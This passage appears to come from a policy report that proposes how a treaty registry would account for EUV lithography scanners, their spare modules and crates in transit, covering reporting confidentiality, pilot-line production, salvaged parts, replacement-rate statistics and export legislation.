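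Chipmakers would have good reason to object to detailed logs. The number of masks a company uses could reveal how many layers it plans to print with High-NA. The dose might give clues about its light-sensitive materials, and a sudden rise in exposures could show that a new process was nearly ready. At a shared laboratory, the next user may be a competitor, and some inspectors may come from countries with rival chip industries. If the rules were too intrusive, companies might move their work from shared laboratories to their own development fabs, where fewer outsiders would notice a violation.

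Managed access, which means agreeing in advance on what inspectors may see, is part of the solution. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, lets a site cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers before a challenge inspection. A research center could similarly put away masks and wafers and turn off screens showing a user's settings. Inspectors could still read serial numbers, check the exposure counter and count the etching tools.

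The other part is aggregate reporting. Each month the host would give the registry one total for the scanner, not broken down by user or mask, and keep the detailed log at the laboratory. To guard against later changes to the log, the host could also send a cryptographic hash of each day's entries, a short code that would no longer match if someone altered them. If the scanner's total did not match the track's, inspectors could ask to see a few randomly chosen days and check them against the hashes, without seeing the rest of the log.

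A single monthly total would not show whether one company was using nearly all of the machine's time, which is what production would probably look like at a shared site, so the host could also report the largest user's share without naming the user. If only one company used the scanner that month, the total would reveal its activity, so the registry could keep the monthly figures confidential and publish only yearly totals for each country. The registry should not try to protect secrets by collecting the figures less often, because in three months a scanner at half use could do the exposures for about 9,600 wafers.

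Companies already publish some of these numbers voluntarily. Intel and ASML announced the million-wafer total. *Intel says it has already passed a million High-NA EUV wafers* (Amir, 2026) reports that this was about three-quarters of all High-NA wafers, which implies that all other users together had run roughly 330,000. The industry would therefore struggle to argue that a confidential monthly total is too sensitive to give to an inspectorate. It would have a stronger objection to sharing information about masks and doses, which is a reason to keep that information at the site.

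### When a pilot line starts making products

A research scanner can gradually shift to production work even if no one intends to cheat. A High-NA machine costs roughly $400 million, according to TrendForce's *imec Secures ASML’s Most Advanced EXE:5200 High-NA EUV for Sub-2nm* (2026), so its owner has a strong incentive to fill idle hours with paying work.

Intel has openly moved from research to production with High-NA scanners in Oregon, where it installed its first one for research in 2024. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) announced that in July 2026 Intel was shipping some of its Panther Lake laptop processors with layers printed on High-NA machines there. When Cutress asked whether these were only test chips, Intel confirmed that they were products going to customers. The announcement does not specify which of Intel's High-NA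 scanners printed the layers, which a registry would have needed to know.

Examining the processors would probably not show which type of EUV machine printed them. Intel has qualified the relevant layers for both types, with matching yields, so it can print the same product on either. The evidence has to come from records at the fab.

Finishing a wafer can take up to six months, so the first wafers for these processors may have gone through a High-NA scanner as early as January 2026. If a treaty reclassified a scanner only when its owner sold the first chip, the change could come half a year late. In that time, a scanner running at half capacity could do the exposures for about 19,000 wafers. The owner should therefore give notice before the first wafer intended for sale enters the machine.

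If the owner gave no notice, the clearest sign would be a lasting rise in exposures, most of them made with a few masks. Even the public totals for High-NA scanners show such a rise. Customers had run more than 400,000 wafers by the end of 2025 and more than 500,000 by April 2026, and the September figures imply a total of about 1.3 million. Average use went from around 30,000 wafers a month to more than 150,000, in the same months that Intel announced production. This evidence is only suggestive, because the totals are rounded, test wafers may not have been counted the same way in each, and more machines were running by the end. Monthly counts for each scanner would have shown the change sooner and identified the machines responsible.

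Repeated use of one mask can also be innocent. Imec, for example, runs standard processes on the Veldhoven prototype to see whether its results stay stable. A research center might also run a scanner hard for several weeks to test its reliability. The registry could ask for an explanation after one unusually busy month, and move the scanner to the production account after three such months unless inspectors accepted the explanation.

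Some pilot lines are intended from the start to become factories. Rapidus opened a line for two-nanometer chips in Chitose in April 2025, according to Hokkaido University's *Research and Development of Core Technologies for Next-Generation Semiconductor Microfabrication*. The company aims to move toward mass production in the second half of fiscal year 2027, Cox reported in *Rapidus Unveils Analysis Center and its Rapidus Chiplet Solutions Hub*. The plant received Japan's first NXE:3800E, a standard EUV model for mass production, according to DQIndia's *Rapidus installs Japan’s first NXE:3800E EUV lithography machinery for semiconductor mass production*. A scanner bought for such a line should go into the production account once it is installed, even if it prints only test wafers for two years. Nobody would then have to detect when production began, and the research ceiling would have more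 room for machines meant to stay in research.

The same rule would cover SK hynix, a South Korean memory maker that installed a High-NA scanner in a production fab in September 2025 to prepare for mass production. The rule would not settle the status of AIST's planned center in Chitose, which Rapidus could use to develop processes for its own plant nearby. If Rapidus ran short of capacity, it might also want to print products on the center's public scanner. The center would then have to report a large share of exposures for one user, and AIST, as custodian, would have to explain those exposures.

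## Accounting for spare modules and machines taken apart for parts

A scanner can stay in the same room for 20 years while engineers replace many of its modules. Each removed module may go to a repair center, a warehouse or a dealer in used equipment. Someone could collect enough of these modules to build an unregistered machine.

### Where the spares are

ASML keeps parts and tools in more than 50 warehouses close to its customers around the world, according to an undated job advertisement for the company from the recruitment firm Randstad. Logistics contractors run the warehouses, which have facilities such as clean rooms for inspecting parts.

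Under the rule proposed for research centers, each contractor would be the custodian of the modules it stores. ASML would still own them and keep its own stock records, so the registry could compare the two sets of records. The advertisement mentions a plan to connect the contractors' stock systems to ASML's. This would make the records less independent, since a false entry in one system could pass automatically into the other. The contractor should therefore save a daily copy of its records that ASML cannot change.

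If a country combined several small warehouses into one material balance area, modules could move between them without a report. The registry should therefore record each warehouse separately for the most important modules.

Repairs happen at another set of sites. By 2023, ASML had local repair centers in the Netherlands, the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and China, according to *Seven ways that ASML is making re-use an everyday mantra* (Middleton, 2023). Its target for 2025 was to repair 10% of the parts that needed service at these centers, so most parts would still have travelled further. ASML had also opened a larger center in Linkou, Taiwan, to reuse material from its factories. It had begun building another in Veldhoven and planned more near its American factories in Wilton and San Diego.

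In 2025 ASML announced a reuse and repair center in Beijing. The company said the center would replace the existing one in China, according to Feng's *ASML to build reuse-and-repair centre in Beijing despite US-China tech tensions*. When a center moves like this, the registry should close the old site's account only after every module in that account has arrived at another site.

ASML reused 85% of returned parts in 2021 and 87% in 2022. It has since reached 90%, short of its goal of 95% by 2025. Some of these parts are repaired and used again. Others are "harvested" from old modules that still contain usable parts. Middleton writes that parts from stock, repair and harvesting have let ASML start building extra modules. An inspector who looked only at ASML's purchases from suppliers would therefore underestimate how many modules it can make.

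Suppliers hold modules as well. Carl Zeiss SMT, for example, keeps finished optics until it ships them to ASML. A module's registry entry should therefore begin with its maker, on the day the maker gives it a serial number. From then on, the number of modules of each type that have been made should equal the number that still exist plus the number certified as destroyed. If a supplier has completed 400 sets of optics, and 340 are in scanners, 30 in machines under assembly, 12 in stock, 5 in repair and 3 in transit, inspectors should have certified the destruction of the other 10.

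### How old parts helped China's EUV prototype

The best public evidence that loose parts matter is Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). It describes a prototype EUV machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen, completed in early 2025 by a team that included former ASML engineers. According to two people familiar with the project, the team salvaged parts from older ASML machines and bought others from ASML's suppliers on secondhand markets, sometimes through intermediaries that hid the final buyer.

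One of these people and another source said that the prototype also contained export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. Nikon declined to comment, and Canon said it was not aware of such reports. About 100 recent graduates worked on taking apart and reassembling components from EUV and DUV machines, with a camera filming each desk. They earned a bonus for successfully reassembling a component.

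Banks regularly auction used chipmaking tools, and Reuters found that auctions in China had sold older ASML lithography equipment as recently as October 2025. A registry would need a rule for these sales. If a lender repossesses a scanner from a bankrupt chipmaker, the lender should become the scanner's custodian and report the buyer when it sells the scanner.

By December 2025 the prototype could generate EUV light, but it had not produced a working chip. Its builders had made it many times larger than ASML's machine to get more power, so it filled nearly an entire factory floor. The government wanted working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. They said it lagged behind ASML's machines largely because the team had struggled to obtain optics like those from Zeiss.

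The account relies on anonymous sources and does not identify which parts came from which machines. Many of the salvaged parts may have come from DUV scanners, which ASML has sold in China in large numbers, unlike EUV machines. If so, parts from ordinary older scanners were useful to an EUV project, which is an argument against exempting old DUV models completely. The salvaged parts did not solve the project's optics problem, however.

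Chinese engineers have since made progress on light sources. In October 2026 a Shanghai startup, Langdao Silex, presented a prototype EUV source that it said used 90% domestic components and would be on the market in three to five years. Its output was 15 watts, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. That output is far below what a commercial machine needs, and experts doubt that China can develop a viable EUV scanner within the next decade, according to *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026). As of early December, there seemed to be no public report of a Chinese EUV machine making working chips.

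Optics have been a problem in China's DUV program too. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that the country's most advanced domestic DUV machine, which Yuliangsheng helped develop, uses projection lenses from Zeiss. According to *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc 2026), Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. If so, the lenses must have reached the Chinese builders indirectly, and used ASML scanners are one possible source.

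If the lenses came from ASML scanners, each new Chinese machine would need the lens from one scanner. Aishengna, which absorbed Yuliangsheng's team, planned to build roughly 20 immersion machines in 2027. If they all used salvaged Zeiss lenses, somebody would have to take apart about 20 older scanners. A registry that recorded dismantled machines would have a good chance of revealing this, while one that counted only working scanners would show a small decline in an aging fleet.

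### Which modules to track

An EUV machine has roughly 100,000 parts, and ASML has about 5,100 suppliers. Tracking every part in the 314 EUV machines that ASML listed as operating in 2026 would take about 31 million entries. Most would be for ordinary items that wouldn't help an inspector determine whether someone is building a scanner.

The registry should track a module only if a scanner cannot print without it, few companies make it, and a new maker would need years to copy it. The module should also have a serial number that stays with it through repairs.

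| Module | Who makes it | How hard it is to copy | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection optics | Carl Zeiss SMT, for ASML's machines | Extremely hard; EUV mirrors take months to produce, and the optics held back China's prototype | Track each set and limit the number of spares |
| Light source | ASML and its California subsidiary Cymer | Hard, though Chinese groups have working EUV prototypes | Track each source, with no limit |
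| Wafer stage | ASML | Hard, because it must position the wafer extremely precisely at high speed | Track each stage, with no limit |
| External interface module, which regulates gas flows in DUV machines | The Dutch firm Lamers | Probably much easier | Do not track |

A scanner needs all four modules, so they all meet the first criterion, but the external interface module fails the others. Reusing one saves ASML €40,000–50,000, which is tiny compared with the price of a scanner, and a capable engineering firm could probably make a substitute.

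The optics do best on every criterion. A set leaves Zeiss as one unit, and engineers probably have little reason to open it afterwards, so its serial number should remain reliable. The registry should also number each large mirror in an EUV set. Otherwise, someone could order "replacement mirrors" one at a time and assemble them into an unregistered set.

Light sources are harder to identify over time because parts inside them wear out. ASML and its supplier VDL, for example, have a process for removing and draining the buckets that collect liquid tin in EUV sources. The serial number should belong to the source's main structure, so that a source with a replaced tin bucket doesn't count as a new one. Wafer stages need a similar rule because ASML takes old ones apart to reuse the parts.

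ASML's current scanners have two wafer stages so they can measure one wafer while printing another. If the registry listed one set of optics, one source and two stages for each machine, the 314 EUV scanners would need 1,256 module entries. Spares would add some more, but the list would still be manageable.

The list of tracked modules should change as the technology spreads. If several countries learned to make good EUV light sources, tracking ASML's would reveal less about who could build a scanner. The parties could review the list every few years, but they should not drop a module merely because someone has announced a prototype.

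### Recording swaps, repairs and scrapped modules

Module entries follow the same double-entry rule as whole-scanner entries. In the table, engineers remove a faulty light source, A, from a hypothetical scanner, 112, and install a spare, B. The last row covers a later decision to take the whole scanner apart.

| Event | Entries | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Swap | B moves from the warehouse's stock to scanner 112; A moves from the scanner to the stock and gets the label "faulty" | A service report with both serial numbers and both pulse counts |
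| Repair | A moves from the stock to the transit account, and then to the repair center's account | A receipt at each end and a list of the main parts replaced |
| Scrapping | A moves to an account for modules awaiting destruction, and leaves it when inspectors certify the destruction | The inspectors' certificate |
| Machine dismantled for parts | Scanner 112 moves to the account for retired and dismantled machines; its optics, source and stages each move to the spares account | A list of modules before and after, signed by the owner and the company doing the work |

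A fab would lose a lot of money if its scanner stood idle while the light source was repaired, so it would normally install a replacement. The repaired source then has no reason to return to the same machine, and might go back into the common stock and end up in a scanner in another country. The registry should therefore record each module's history under its own serial number as well as under the scanner it came from.

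The repair center should report a module as faulty even if it looks beyond repair. Otherwise an owner could declare a good module broken, keep it off the list and use it elsewhere. The draft AI treaty has a similar rule for broken chips.

The registry needs an extra entry when a module is built from harvested parts. Suppose ASML builds one good wafer stage from the best parts of three old ones. The new stage should get its own serial number, linked to the three old ones. The old entries should stay open until inspectors confirm that the remains of each old stage are scrap. Otherwise, someone could build an unregistered stage from the leftovers of several such jobs.

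Dismantled scanners can be double counted. Scanner 112 still counts as a whole machine in the retired account, because the registry identifies a machine by its main frame, and its optics now also count as a spare set. This slightly overstates how much equipment exists, but the overstatement is useful. The owner can remove the extra entry only by letting inspectors see the frame destroyed, and until then someone could fit new modules to it.

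The certificate for a dismantled machine should list the locations of the frame and every tracked module. ASML's public figures do not include this information for its 26 decommissioned EUV machines.

### How many scanners the loose modules could become

A list of 300 spare modules may sound alarming, but if all 300 are light sources, nobody can build a scanner from them. A better measure is the number of complete-machine equivalents, meaning the number of whole scanners that someone could assemble from the stock:

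complete-machine equivalents = the smallest value of (stock ÷ number needed per machine), rounded down

The calculation covers every type of module that the holder cannot make or buy elsewhere. The table gives an example for an invented country that cannot make any of the four items.

| Module | In stock | Needed per machine | Enough for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light source | 12 | 1 | 12 machines |
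| Wafer stage | 14 | 2 | 7 machines |
| Main frame | 5 | 1 | 5 machines |
| Projection optics | 3 | 1 | 3 machines |

The country has 34 loose modules, but they count as only three complete-machine equivalents because it has only three sets of optics. Ten more light sources would not change that count. One more set of optics would raise it to four and a second to five, at which point the number of frames would also limit it.

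This is why a ceiling on spare optics would achieve most of what a ceiling on all spares would. If the treaty allowed one spare set of optics for every 50 scanners in service, a country with 300 scanners could hold six sets. It could build at most six extra machines from its spares, however many light sources and stages it stored.

The number of complete-machine equivalents depends heavily on which modules the country can make itself. A country with two light sources and enough of every other module for three machines has two complete-machine equivalents, but it would have three if it learned to build light sources. It could therefore get closer to building an unlisted scanner without acquiring any new modules. The registry should publish the calculation with and without each module that a country might plausibly make.

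The registry should calculate complete-machine equivalents from all the stocks that one country or company controls. A warehouse with three sets of optics and no stages has zero complete-machine equivalents, and so does another with eight stages and no optics, but together they may have three. The total should include faulty modules, because someone could repair them in secret.

The registry has to do this sum separately for each family of scanner, since High-NA optics do not fit a standard EUV machine. But ASML deliberately designs some parts to work in several systems, according to Middleton. If two models can use the same stage, the registry has to count each stage only once. With four shared stages, at two per machine, a country could complete two machines in total, not two of each model.

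For most holders, the figure overstates the danger, because someone with all the main modules would still need thousands of smaller parts, the right software and engineers who know how to align the machine. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, accepted in an April 2026 report on DUV exports that China might smuggle a lithography machine "in pieces", but argued that assembling one is much harder than buying one whole. ASML, as the vendor, has the necessary parts, software and engineers, so the figure could be close to the truth for its own stocks.

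### What replacement rates can reveal

Someone who wants modules for an unlisted scanner could order them as replacements for registered ones. The registry can look for this by comparing the number of modules a fleet uses with the number expected to fail.

Suppose a country has 100 scanners and each has a 10% chance of needing a new light source in a given year. The fleet should then use about ten sources a year. If failures are independent, the actual number roughly follows the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of rare events. The probability of exactly k failures when the average is ten is:

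P(k) = e⁻¹⁰ × 10ᵏ / k!

The probabilities for 18 and above add up to about 1.4%, so it would be worth questioning the owners of a fleet that ordered 18 or more sources. It would also be worth questioning the owners of a fleet that ordered three or fewer, which has a probability of about 1%, because they might be getting parts from a supplier or a dismantled machine that the registry doesn't know about.

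A high count is not proof of cheating, and many of the innocent explanations are common:

- A supplier may have delivered a faulty batch, so that many modules fail together.
- The machines may be older or busier than the registry assumed.
- The fab may be replacing modules early, or upgrading them, before they fail.
- A new warehouse may be building up its first stock.
- Owners may be stockpiling because they expect new export controls.

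The registry would also get false alarms by chance. If it ran the test once a year on three types of module in each of 50 fleets, it would make 150 comparisons. With a threshold that an honest fleet crosses 1.4% of the time, it should expect about two alarms a year even if nobody cheated.

The test also tends to miss small thefts. If the owner of the 100 scanners ordered three extra light sources in a year, the total would reach 18 only if at least 15 others had failed, and the probability of that is about 8%. Even with eight extra sources, the total would reach the threshold only about 54% of the time. Small thefts are somewhat easier to detect over a longer period. Over five years the fleet should use about 50 sources, with a standard deviation of about seven, so three extra a year would put the total roughly two standard deviations above the average.

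A much better check for tracked modules is to match each new one with the old one it replaces. Whenever a new source goes into a scanner, the old one has to come out. If a fleet receives 18 new sources and sends back 18 old ones with the right serial numbers, none has gone missing, even in an unusual year. If it sends back only 15, the registry should ask about the other three immediately, without waiting for a statistical test. The vendor could help by withholding a replacement until the operator returns the old module or has an approved reason to keep it.

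Replacement rates are more useful for smaller parts that the registry does not number individually. An unlisted scanner would need these parts too. Suppose each machine uses 20 of a certain part a year. A fleet of 100 machines would use about 2,000, with a standard deviation of about 45, so the 20 used by one hidden machine would be impossible to detect. A site with five machines would use about 100, with a standard deviation of ten. Twenty extra parts there would be two standard deviations above average, which is enough to justify a visit.

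Failure rates for ASML's main modules do not appear to be public, so the registry could not just copy these assumptions. It would need several years of failure data from the vendor, preferably broken down by model and by how heavily owners use the machines. A vendor could exaggerate the failure rate to hide diversions. The registry could check the vendor's figures against repair centers' records and fabs' maintenance logs.

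### How export rules treat parts and servicing

The Dutch and American export control lists both cover certain components of chipmaking equipment, but parts outside the lists can often move without a license. Export controls are meant to keep equipment away from certain buyers, and they do not produce a complete record of who holds which equipment.

A license is also poor evidence of what happened to a module. It permits an exporter to send the module to a particular buyer, but the buyer may later install it in a different machine or sell it. A registry would need an additional entry for each such installation or sale.

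Servicing is a separate issue because it can keep an existing scanner running without a new export. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that immersion DUV machines need specialized maintenance about every six months, and ASML often provides it on site in China. The institute recommends that the United States and its allies stop this work on machines capable of making near-frontier chips. It also recommends controls on vital components, though it considers controls on complete machines more urgent.

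The MATCH Act would put much of this into American law. Its sponsors introduced it in the House on April 2, 2026, and the Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on April 22, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). A summary from the Office of Senator Kim describes a ban on selling or servicing the most important chipmaking equipment anywhere in a "country of concern". The bill would also have cut off foreign exports and technical support to all facilities of five Chinese companies, including Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC.

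Allies and American technology companies objected, and the sponsors removed some of the restrictions. The revised bill still restricted ASML's immersion DUV machines countrywide, according to Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure*.

Baumgartner's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), proposed in June for the House defense bill, is especially detailed about parts. It covers components as well as complete machines, and officials would have to consider optics, lasers and DUV light sources. Any amount of American content could bring a foreign-made item under the rules. Exports to advanced chip fabs in China would face a presumption of denial, except for existing foreign-owned fabs. The same restrictions would apply to exports to Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment, which might use the parts to build their own scanners.

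The amendment would require a license for servicing at these facilities. It defines servicing to include installation, repair, refurbishment, training and software updates, whether done in person or remotely. A scanner registry could use a similar definition to decide which jobs a vendor must report, since almost any of them might show where a machine is or which modules it contains. The registry could also cover transfers within a country, as the amendment does, so that a fab would have to report a module it passed to a neighboring fab.

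Versions of the bill differ on how long allies would have to adopt matching controls. The amendment gives them 240 days, with a possible 60-day extension, while *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports 150 days. After the deadline, the United States would apply its own controls to their equipment. The Dutch foreign ministry called such measures "unacceptable between partners".

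The MATCH Act had not become law by December 8, 2026. MeriTalk reported that the House passed its annual defense bill in July by 219 votes to 206, and the Act's supporters later tried to include it in the final version of that bill. But Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, said the Act was too broad and needed changes first, which could delay it until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). The Dutch trade minister was due in Washington that week to argue for changes, according to Darroch's *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act* (2026).

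Even the delay could affect a future registry, because Chinese chipmakers have a reason to stockpile modules while they can still buy them, as they did with whole machines before earlier controls took effect. The baseline for spare parts, like the one for demonstration systems, should therefore come from earlier years.

If the bill passed, Chinese fabs that could no longer get parts from ASML would probably take some scanners apart to keep others running. This would put optics, stages and light sources into circulation without an ASML engineer there to record them, so the registry would depend on the Chinese government to report them.

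## Accounting for machines in crates between sites

When a scanner is shipped to a customer, its optics, light source and wafer stages travel in separate crates, perhaps on separate aircraft, so nobody can inspect the whole machine in transit. The registry should still count it as one scanner in the transit account, with a named custodian for the whole journey.

### How a scanner travels

A scanner travels partly dismantled, and handlers have to protect the parts from shocks and extreme temperatures throughout the journey, according to DHL's *Focus on the details*. Engineers Ireland reports that when Intel moved an EUV machine from Oregon to Ireland, single pieces weighed up to 15 tonnes.

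The delivery of Intel's first High-NA machine is the best documented. The first crates left Veldhoven on December 21, 2023. In April 2024 Intel announced that the machine had come in more than 250 crates inside 43 freight containers. Several cargo planes flew them to Seattle, and 20 trucks took them on to Oregon. By the time of the announcement, about four months after the first crates left, engineers had finished assembling the machine and started calibrating it. ASML put the installation time at six months, according to a press report reposted on SemiWiki.

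Public accounts of this delivery disagree. AnandTech's *ASML's First High-NA EUV Litho Scanner Arrives At Intel* gives 13 truck-sized containers instead of 43, and Tom's Hardware reports a container landing in Portland instead of Seattle. The sources may use "container" differently or describe different parts of the shipment. But all of them give about 250 crates, so the crate is the best unit for a registry to count.

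Published weights are also inconsistent. According to Gore-Langton, ASML puts an EUV machine at about 180 tonnes, while Intel gives just over 150 tonnes for the larger High-NA type. The two figures probably cover different sets of equipment. The vendor should therefore weigh each crate before it leaves, so that the receiver has an exact weight to check against.

In June 2024 APM Terminals handled a trial sea shipment of an ASML reticle stage, the unit that holds the mask, at its Maasvlakte II terminal in Rotterdam (APM Terminals, 2024). A voyage from Rotterdam to East Asia usually takes more than a month, compared with a few days by air. If ASML sent the heavy frame by sea and the optics by air, the crates of one machine would arrive weeks apart.

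The registry could not follow everything ASML ships, since the company sent about 150,000 shipments of parts in 2018. Only whole scanners and the tracked modules (optics, light sources and wafer stages) need entries in the transit account.

### Who answers for a machine in pieces

The one-custodian rule is harder to apply when several companies are carrying a machine's crates at once. The registry can solve this by listing one party, normally the vendor, as responsible for the machine until it arrives, and separately recording each crate's holder, the company that last signed for it.

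| Step | What the registry records | Custodian of the machine | Holder of the crates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing | A list of all the crates, which nobody can change afterwards | Vendor | Vendor |
| Departure | Vendor's account goes down by one, transit account goes up by one | Vendor | First carrier |
| Handover to another carrier | The new holder of each crate | Vendor | The carrier that signed last |
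| Customs crossing | Date, place and declaration number | Vendor | Carrier, or customs if it keeps a crate |
| Arrival | A receipt for each crate; once the frame and all tracked modules are there, transit goes down by one and the buyer's account goes up by one | Vendor, then buyer | Buyer |
| Unpacking | Serial numbers, checked against the packing list | Buyer | Buyer |
| First operation | Date of first light at the new site | Buyer | None |

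The packing list gives each crate's number, weight and seal number, and the serial number of any tracked module inside. The vendor files it with the registry before departure. Carriers should get a version without the contents, because a thief could use the full list to find the crate that holds the optics.

With 250 crates and five handovers, a delivery would need 1,250 receipts. Barcodes make this manageable, but a crate could still go missing at any handover. The IAEA recommends planning nuclear shipments for the shortest travel time and the fewest transfers. It also recommends using special locks and seals, and notifying the receiver in advance to make sure it is ready for the delivery. These measures would also suit lithography scanners. Drafters could look for more detailed rules in the IAEA's *Security of Nuclear Material in Transport*, a guide for governments that may also help shippers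 and carriers.

Customs officers have a right to look inside crates, but opening one outside a clean room could ruin the optics. The registry could ask customs to inspect these crates at the buyer's site instead. If officers cut a seal, they should fit a new one and report both seal numbers.

Between arrival and first operation, the machine should be in the buyer's account with the status "in installation". The buyer may leave crates unopened for weeks, so it may find a wrong serial number long after the transit entry has closed. The buyer would then report a shipper–receiver difference, and the vendor would have to help explain it.

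When an owner moves a scanner between two of its own sites, the owner should be the custodian throughout. These moves are harder to check because the sender and the receiver are the same company, so neither has a reason to contradict the other. The vendor can often provide a second record. ASML, for example, offers a relocation service in which its engineers plan the move and supply rented tools. The registry could require ASML to report each relocation it handles, and could compare those reports with the owner's entries.

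Returned packaging offers one more check. Customers send crates and transport tools back to ASML after an installation or relocation, and the company aims to reuse at least 80% of this material, according to Middleton. Some of it is distinctive, such as the containers for High-NA machines, which TechPowerUp describes as more than seven meters long and three meters wide. If the registry numbered these large items, their return would help confirm that somebody had unpacked the machine. It would also help settle disputes like the one in 2026 over exports of EUV-related equipment.

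### Why custody should not follow ownership

Ownership of a machine can change in transit, which complicates making the owner answerable for it. Most international sales use Incoterms, standard delivery terms from the International Chamber of Commerce. Under "free carrier" (FCA), the risk of loss passes to the buyer when the seller hands the goods to the buyer's carrier. Under "delivered at place" (DAP), the risk stays with the seller until the goods reach the agreed address. ASML's *General terms and conditions* make DAP the default for its suppliers, so a module on its way to Veldhoven normally travels at the supplier's risk. Incoterms do not determine who owns the goods, so the contract has to settle that separately.

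A scanner may change owners within ASML. The company sells its machines in Taiwan, South Korea, China and the United States through local subsidiaries, according to its tax report for 2025. Most new machines travel directly from the Netherlands to the customer, so the sale from one ASML company to another might not appear in the shipping records.

Other machines arrive long before the customer buys them. ASML ships some systems with a free-use or evaluation period and expects the customer to buy them at the end (ASML, 2025). Payments due under these arrangements came to about €627 million at the end of 2025, roughly the price of two or three EUV machines. If custody followed ownership, ASML could remain responsible for scanners that a customer was already running in its own fab, and a buyer under FCA terms might be responsible for crates that had not yet left the Netherlands.

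The registry should therefore tie custody to signed receipts and record the owner in a separate field. Sale terms would affect custody only when the buyer hires the carrier. The vendor then has little control once the crates are on the truck, so the buyer should become the custodian when its carrier signs for them. The machine would stay in the transit account. The contract would have to name the point of transfer before the machine departs, and the two governments would need a similar agreement about which of them is responsible for the shipment.

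### When a delivery does not go to plan

Each crate should have an expected arrival date, and the whole machine should have a transit limit of perhaps 30 days by air or 60 by sea, somewhat longer than the missile treaties allowed. The table lists proposed rules for five common problems. A query means the custodian has to explain what happened, but it is not yet an accusation.

| Problem | When the transit entry closes | What triggers a query |
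|---|---|---|
| Crates arrive on different days | When the main frame and every tracked module are at the site | A crate is three days late by air or ten by sea, or the machine produces light while the entry is open |
| The machine spends months in a warehouse | When it reaches its final site | No signed warehouse receipt within two days, a broken seal, or six months without a delivery date |
| It stops in a country outside the treaty | At the final destination | An unannounced stop, a stay of more than three days, or a changed seal |
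| The buyer or a government cancels the delivery | When the vendor or another approved custodian has received the frame and every tracked module | No new destination within ten days |
| The vendor sends it to another buyer | When the new buyer has received the frame and every tracked module | The crates change course before the registry approves, or the buyer changes a second time |

New models normally arrive in stages. Before ASML delivered the first EXE:5200, its chief executive spoke of sending a customer the "first modules", according to Techzine's *ASML soon to deliver high-NA-EUV machine for mass production*. Albany's High-NA scanner also arrived in parts, Hess reported in *Albany NanoTech Complex acquires ASML High NA EUV tools for chip research* (2026).

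The registry would close a machine's in-transit entry when the frame and the tracked modules have arrived. Any other missing crate would remain recorded as a separate difference. If the first crate were enough to close the entry, a vendor could deliver a box of cables and send the optics somewhere else. Waiting for every crate could keep a working scanner listed as "in transit" for months because of a lost box of bolts.

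**Storage.** A machine may be finished before the customer's building is ready. Intel's site in Ireland needed 18 months of design and construction before it could receive its first EUV machine. ASML sometimes invoices a customer for a finished machine but keeps it until the customer wants it, an arrangement called bill-and-hold. The machine should stay in the vendor's factory account because it has not moved, even though the customer has bought it.

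The transit account should have a separate part for machines in outside warehouses, listing the warehouse operator as custodian and an exact address. The 30- or 60-day limit would pause while a machine was there. A crated scanner cannot print anything, but it is a nearly complete kit for a secret fab, and a warehouse attracts less attention than a cleanroom. Inspectors should therefore visit every few months to check the seals, which they can do without opening the crates.

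**Stops outside the treaty.** Cargo flights between Europe and East Asia often stop to refuel, and inspectors would have no rights at an airport in a country outside the treaty. The vendor should name every planned stop in advance and keep the crates on the aircraft if it can. Inspectors could then check the seals at the next airport in a member country. Bad weather or a technical fault can force an aircraft to land elsewhere, so the carrier would have to report an unannounced stop promptly, but the stop would not in itself be a violation.

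Cancellations should be rare once a machine has left the factory. ASML's contracts usually include cancellation penalties, and a customer can return a machine only if it fails to meet the agreed specifications. A government can also stop a delivery. In late 2023 the Dutch government partly revoked a license for two DUV models bound for China. If this happens while the crates are in transit, the order ends but the carrier still has the machine, so the registry should leave the entry open until somebody signs for the machine. If the machine goes back to the vendor, the vendor should check it against the original packing list before it returns to the factory account.

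**Rerouting.** Shipping to a new buyer's country may require a different export license, so the registry should approve the change before the vendor redirects the crates. The first buyer should also confirm that it no longer expects the machine, or both buyers might list it. The original time limit must keep running after the destination changes. Otherwise, a vendor could keep a machine in transit for years by finding a new "buyer" every month.

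### A worked example with a missing crate

Suppose a vendor sends a scanner from the Netherlands to a fab in South Korea in March 2027. The machine fills 40 crates, an illustrative number. Crate 31 holds one of the two wafer stages.

| Date | Event | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | All 40 crates leave the factory | Factory −1, transit +1 |
| March 4 | The fab signs for 25 crates from the first aircraft | 15 crates outstanding, no change to the accounts |
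| March 8 | The fab signs for 14 crates from the second aircraft | Difference of one crate |
| March 9 | Deadline for the fab to report the difference | The registry queries the vendor and the carrier |
| March 15 | Deadline to find crate 31 | The difference closes, or the vendor files a special report |

The difference is simple to calculate:

crates sent − crates received = 40 − 39 = 1

The machine count does not change on March 8. The fab has most of a scanner, but the wafer stage, a tracked module, is missing, so the machine stays in the transit account and the vendor remains its custodian. The fab also leaves the packing list unchanged, because if it changed the list to 39 crates, the books would balance and nobody would look for the wafer stage.

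The receipts narrow the search. If the airline scanned crate 31 in Amsterdam on March 5 but nobody scanned it in South Korea, the airline has to account for it. Suppose the airline finds the crate in an Amsterdam warehouse and delivers it on March 14 with the seal intact. The fab checks the stage's serial number, the difference falls to zero, and the registry moves the scanner from the transit account to the fab's account the same day.

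If the crate is still missing on March 15, it makes little sense to keep the whole machine listed as in transit, since the other 39 crates are at the fab. The vendor files a special report about the missing wafer stage. The registry moves the scanner to the fab's account as "in installation, incomplete" and lists the stage separately under the vendor's name. That entry stays open until someone finds the stage or proves it was destroyed, even if the vendor sends a replacement the next day. The replacement comes out of the spares account and gets its own transit entry.

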